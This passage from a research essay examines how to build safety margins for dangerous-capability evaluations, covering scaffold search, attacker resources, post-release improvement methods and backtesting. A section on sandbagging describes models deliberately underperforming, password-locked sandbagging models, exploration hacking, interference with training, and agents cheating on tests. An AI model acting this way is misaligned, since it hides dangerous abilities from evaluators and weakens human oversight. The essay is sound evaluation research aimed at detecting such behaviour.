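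Requiring two abilities gives the argument some protection against a faulty test. If each test had a 10% chance of missing an ability the model has, and the errors were independent, both would miss only 1% of the time. But elicitation failures remove much of this protection, because a poor scaffold or a model that holds back could lower both scores at once.

The best support for premise 3 comes from proxy tasks that require the same steps as the real attack, and from people with known skills who attempt the same tasks for comparison. The cyber template recommends both experiments and expert judgement. It also warns that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on, so outsiders should check the selection.

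### A model that holds back

A model sandbags when it deliberately scores lower than it could. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test designed to provoke this. A prompt tells the model that it has already answered 10 questions correctly, and that any model with more than 10 correct answers out of 20 will lose its ability to plan an analysis, check results and run code. A wrong answer on the next question counts as sandbagging only if another model reads the full reasoning and judges the error to be deliberate. The wrong answer alone is not enough, because the evaluator may not know whether the model could have answered correctly.

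The 2024 cyber template described such behaviour as very unlikely in models of the time. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites work, also from 2024, in which some models strategically underperformed of their own accord.

Scaffold search is a weak remedy for a model that fails tests on purpose. A search keeps whatever raises the score, so it might find a prompt that makes the test look like ordinary work. But if the model fails on purpose in every scaffold, all the candidates get the same score and the search has no basis for choosing among them.

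The model could also hold back as the proposer, for instance by writing scaffolds that run properly but lack a useful tool. This would be harder to notice, because nobody knows how good its best proposal would have been. An evaluator can use several other models as proposers and compare the results. If the model's scaffolds are much worse than those of models with similar programming skills, the evaluator has reason to suspect that it is holding back.

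The usual remedy for the solver is to fine-tune it on successful solutions to some tasks and test it on others. Deliberate failure may be a simple habit that a few examples can remove. But *Safety Cases* lists several ways such training can fail to bring out an ability. The examples may be too few or too similar, the training process may fail technically, or the model may work best with a method that the examples don't show. A sufficiently advanced model might also interfere with its own training.

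Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning can lower a model's scores even without any deception. Training Qwen on Opus 4.8's successful solutions raised its score on SWE-bench Verified by 4 points but lowered its scores on the other two benchmarks by 4.6 and 9.2 points. Anyone who tested only those two benchmarks would have concluded that the model had little hidden ability, although a better scaffold or different training would have shown otherwise.

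Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples, because the model makes its own attempts and the training rewards those that succeed. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) notes that the safety case is stronger if a model still can't do something dangerous after this training. But a model that recognises the situation could avoid trying any approach that works, leaving the training nothing to reward.

Multiple-choice tests allow another check, which psychologists use to detect people who fake memory problems. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right by guessing, and 12 or fewer only about once in a thousand tests. A score of 12 therefore suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. According to *Below-Chance Blindness*, small models told to underperform tend to favour certain answer positions instead, so this check would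 miss them. It is also of little use for agents that have to write a working attack, because guessing would almost never succeed and a score can't fall noticeably below that.

Evaluators can at least measure how well their methods detect models known to sandbag. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models. Some underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, while others were decoys that performed normally. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. Researchers could test scaffold search on the same kind of model. If a search can't recover an ability that they know a model has, its failure to find that ability in another model is weak evidence that the other model lacks it.

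### Matching the attacker

Some rules already require a version of premise 5. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's policy with a similar aim and gives it 75% on this point, but notes that the policy doesn't specify what resources it assumes attackers have or how much compute goes into fine-tuning. Without those details, an outsider can't check whether the evaluators' elicitation matched what attackers could do.

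The premise is easiest to defend for a lone attacker. A team of fifty specialists with full logs and a version of the model that never refuses should get further than one person with a laptop. The premise is much harder to defend for a state. The cyber template points out that states may have private collections of software flaws, which would be better training data than evaluators can get. States also have good reasons to keep their improvements secret.

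The comparison involves more than money. The cyber study gave its agents clear feedback after each attempt, which an attacker on a live system may not get. METR's (2024) example protocol suggests a run-time budget of at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task. This is a sensible minimum, but an attacker with a valuable target might spend far more.

A widely available model also faces many attackers, and the most successful one matters most. Suppose 1,000 teams each run a search, and the true quality of their scaffolds has a standard deviation of 4 points. The best scaffold will be about 13 points better than the average one. An evaluator who is as good as a typical team and runs a single search will therefore usually fall well short of the best, even if no team has more skill or money than the others.

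### Methods that improve after the test

Taken literally, premise 6 is false. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that improve a finished model, such as tools, prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. They measured each technique by its compute-equivalent gain, or how many times more training compute a developer would have needed for the same improvement. Most gains exceeded a factor of 5, the lower end of AISI's range. Any fine-tuning the techniques required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many more people can afford these improvements than can afford to train a leading model.

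Evaluators can shorten the period that the premise has to cover by treating the deployment as a series of short, stationary stretches, in which the model and the available methods hardly change. They test the model at the start of each stretch and repeat the search whenever better methods appear. If the score gets too close to the threshold, the developer restricts or withdraws the model. Automated search suits this approach because a new proposer can rerun an old search with little human work.

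Suppose new methods add 2 points a month to what a model can do. If the evaluator tests every three months and the developer needs another month to respond, the estimate has to allow 8 points for progress over those four months.

This only works if the evaluator hears about new methods and the developer is willing to act. The cyber template suggests that evaluators follow public leaderboards for agents, but attackers may not publish what they find. It also acknowledges that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product, and that harm could happen before anyone responds.

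The developer also has to control the weights. Once it has released them, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't withdraw the model if a later test shows that it is dangerous. If the margin shrinks by 2 points a month, a 20-point margin would be gone after ten months, but the copies would remain in use. Theft of the weights would have the same effect. A safety argument for a released model therefore has to cover future methods, including further training by anyone, for as long as people can run the model. Few inability arguments could meet that standard unless the model is very weak.

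### Errors in both directions

Several of these failures make a model look weaker than it is, while others make it look stronger.

| Error | Effect on the estimated maximum |
|---|---|
| The search misses better scaffolds | Too low |
| The model sandbags | Too low |
| The attacker has more money, data or feedback than the evaluator | Too low |
| Lucky scores during the search | Too high |
| Shortcuts that work only on the benchmark | Too high |
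| Cheating that the scoring program accepts | Too high |
| Help that the attacker could not get, such as a secret model as proposer | Too high |

Fine-tuning can make the estimate of a model's abilities too high or too low. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) points out that heavy training on similar tasks may teach the model abilities it didn't have, while too little may leave sandbagging in place. The new abilities make the estimate too high for an attacker who can only use the model through a website and so can't train it, but not for one who has the weights and could teach it the same things.

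These errors mean that the highest score in a search log is neither a lower nor an upper bound. Suppose the best score in a search is 42%, but the scaffold's true success rate is 30% and the rest is luck and shortcuts. Then 42% is too high to be a lower bound if no scaffold can truly exceed 38%, and too low to be an upper bound if an attacker could build one that achieves 50%.

A retest on held-out tasks would give about 30%, which is a valid lower bound for tasks of that kind, within sampling error. The evaluator also has to check how the agent got its results, because a way of cheating may work on the held-out tasks too. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that agents sometimes use their tools to cheat on tests, and it built software that searches its evaluation records for such cases. Even after these checks, the result is only a lower bound, and an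 upper bound requires an allowance for everything that makes the estimate too low.

### How large a safety margin should be

That allowance is the safety margin, which *Safety Cases* considers necessary because a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for a task. Davidson and colleagues similarly propose a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a lower capability level than the one that seems dangerous.

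In early 2024, METR tried to measure how large the margin should be. It ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, with a budget of 500,000 tokens per task. The figures are success rates in percent, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training, simple scaffold | 5 ± 2 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, simple scaffold | 30 ± 6 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, METR's best scaffold | 38 ± 6 |

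METR calculated that OpenAI's post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, added 26 points. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Its best scaffold had more tools and generated eight candidate actions at each step, and a second model, trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, chose between them. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well for agent tasks, but it still expected substantial room for improvement.

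METR said these estimates could be too high or too low. It chose tasks partly because they were likely to show differences between its agents, which could exaggerate the gains. But it left out several obvious techniques and could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service, so an actor with the weights might have gained more. Few of the tasks tested anything dangerous, and developers may have optimised their models less for dangerous tasks.

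These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Starace found that the gap between scaffolds doesn't reliably shrink as models improve, so an evaluator can't assume that newer models need a smaller margin. A margin measured on one model may not suit the next, because scaffolds help some models and hinder others, as Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also found.

### A worked example

Suppose the best scaffold from a search scores 30% on 100 held-out tasks, and the evaluator considers the model dangerous at 50%. Several factors could close this 20-point gap.

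| What the margin might have to cover | Points |
|---|---|
| Sampling error on 100 tasks (one-sided 95% limit) | 7.5 |
| More scaffold work by people, if METR's 2024 result applies | 8, but possibly 15 |
| The best of 20 similar searches instead of an average one | 7.5 |
| Four months of progress at 2 points a month | 8 |
| Post-training like OpenAI's for GPT-4 | 26 |

The sampling error is 1.645 times the standard error of 4.6 points. METR's gain of 8 points has an uncertainty of about 7.1 points on the same basis, if the errors in its two scores were independent. The estimate for the search again assumes a standard deviation of 4 points between runs and an attacker who can tell which result is best.

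Start with an attacker who takes the scaffold from the search and improves it by hand. The two uncertainties are unlikely to be at their worst together, so the evaluator can combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$30 + 8 + \sqrt{7.5^2+7.1^2} \approx 48.3.$$

This is below the 50% threshold, but it leaves less than 2 points for all other gains. If the attacker can also use the best of 20 searches, the estimate rises to about 56%. Four months of progress or the ability to retrain the model would also push it over the threshold. The 20-point margin is therefore justified only for an attacker with modest resources and no access to the weights, and only for a few weeks.

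The evaluator can improve the estimate by using 400 held-out tasks, which reduces the sampling error to 3.8 points. The evaluator can also run the 20 searches and retest the best scaffold, to measure the attacker's advantage instead of guessing it. The measured score may rise, but the margin added to it can then be smaller.

The 8 points from METR are the weakest part of this calculation, because a scaffold that adds 8 points on one set of tasks may add 2 or 30 on another. An evaluator should measure such gains on tasks close to the dangerous one. For experiments like this, AISI's elicitation protocol includes a suitable baseline, a pilot study, precautions against leaked test answers and reports of both failed and successful attempts. AISI also thinks that elicitation experiments could help forecast future capabilities. For example, if each doubling of the search effort adds 3 points, an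 attacker who can search 16 times as much as the evaluator might gain another 12.

Percentages are also an awkward unit for a margin, because a small change in difficulty can change a score greatly. *Safety Cases* suggests testing easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that fails even these has a larger margin than one that fails only the full task.

METR's 2024 protocol turns this idea into a number. It sorts tasks into levels, each with tasks four times as long as the level below, and adds up the agent's success rates to get a total L. The agent's horizon in hours is then

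$$H=\frac{4^{L}}{60}.$$

An agent that solves 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks on the lowest five levels, and none above, has an L of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. If better elicitation would add 0.5 to L, the horizon would double to 3.4 hours. Under the protocol, developers make such an adjustment before they compare the score with a threshold. Before they release the weights, they also consider how much the score could rise with further fine-tuning.

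### Testing the margin on older models

A backtest is the most direct way to check whether a margin is large enough. An evaluator takes an older model and runs a search using only the methods and proposers that existed when the model came out. The evaluator then adds the margin to the held-out score and compares the total with the best score anyone later achieved with the same weights.

Nobody appears to have published such a test of scaffold search. The closest proposal is METR's recommendation, in its elicitation guidelines, to check evaluators' declarations afterwards. Another team could try to improve the model's score significantly, and evaluators could compare the agent's later performance with the projection. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) backtested methods for predicting the scores of new models, and its agent tests used a deliberately simple scaffold.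 A backtest of a safety margin would instead keep the model fixed and let the scaffolds improve.

In earlier comparisons on the benchmark of scientific papers, a 20-point margin would have covered the 8-point gap between the evaluators' scaffold and the vendor's for Claude Opus 4.5, but not the 44-point gap for GPT-5.4. The evaluators' scaffold did not come from an automated search, and a search might have closed part of the gap. Still, the GPT-5.4 result shows that the gap for an occasional model can exceed a margin that looks generous for most.

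A good backtest would have to use an old proposer, because a modern one may know the later methods from its training data. The test tasks may have appeared online since the old model was trained, but this matters less if its weights haven't changed and its agent has no internet access. The later record may also be a lucky score, so the evaluator should rerun the scaffold that set it on new tasks.

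The opposite problem is harder to solve. People usually stop working on a model once a better one is out, so the best later score may be far below what the old model could have achieved, and a margin that passes the backtest could still be too small. Evaluators could reduce this problem by offering a prize for the best scaffold built for an old model, or by running a long search for one with the newest proposers.

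One model would not be enough either. If a margin held for 20 independently chosen models, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The models would also have to resemble the one being evaluated, and a new leading model may have few good matches.
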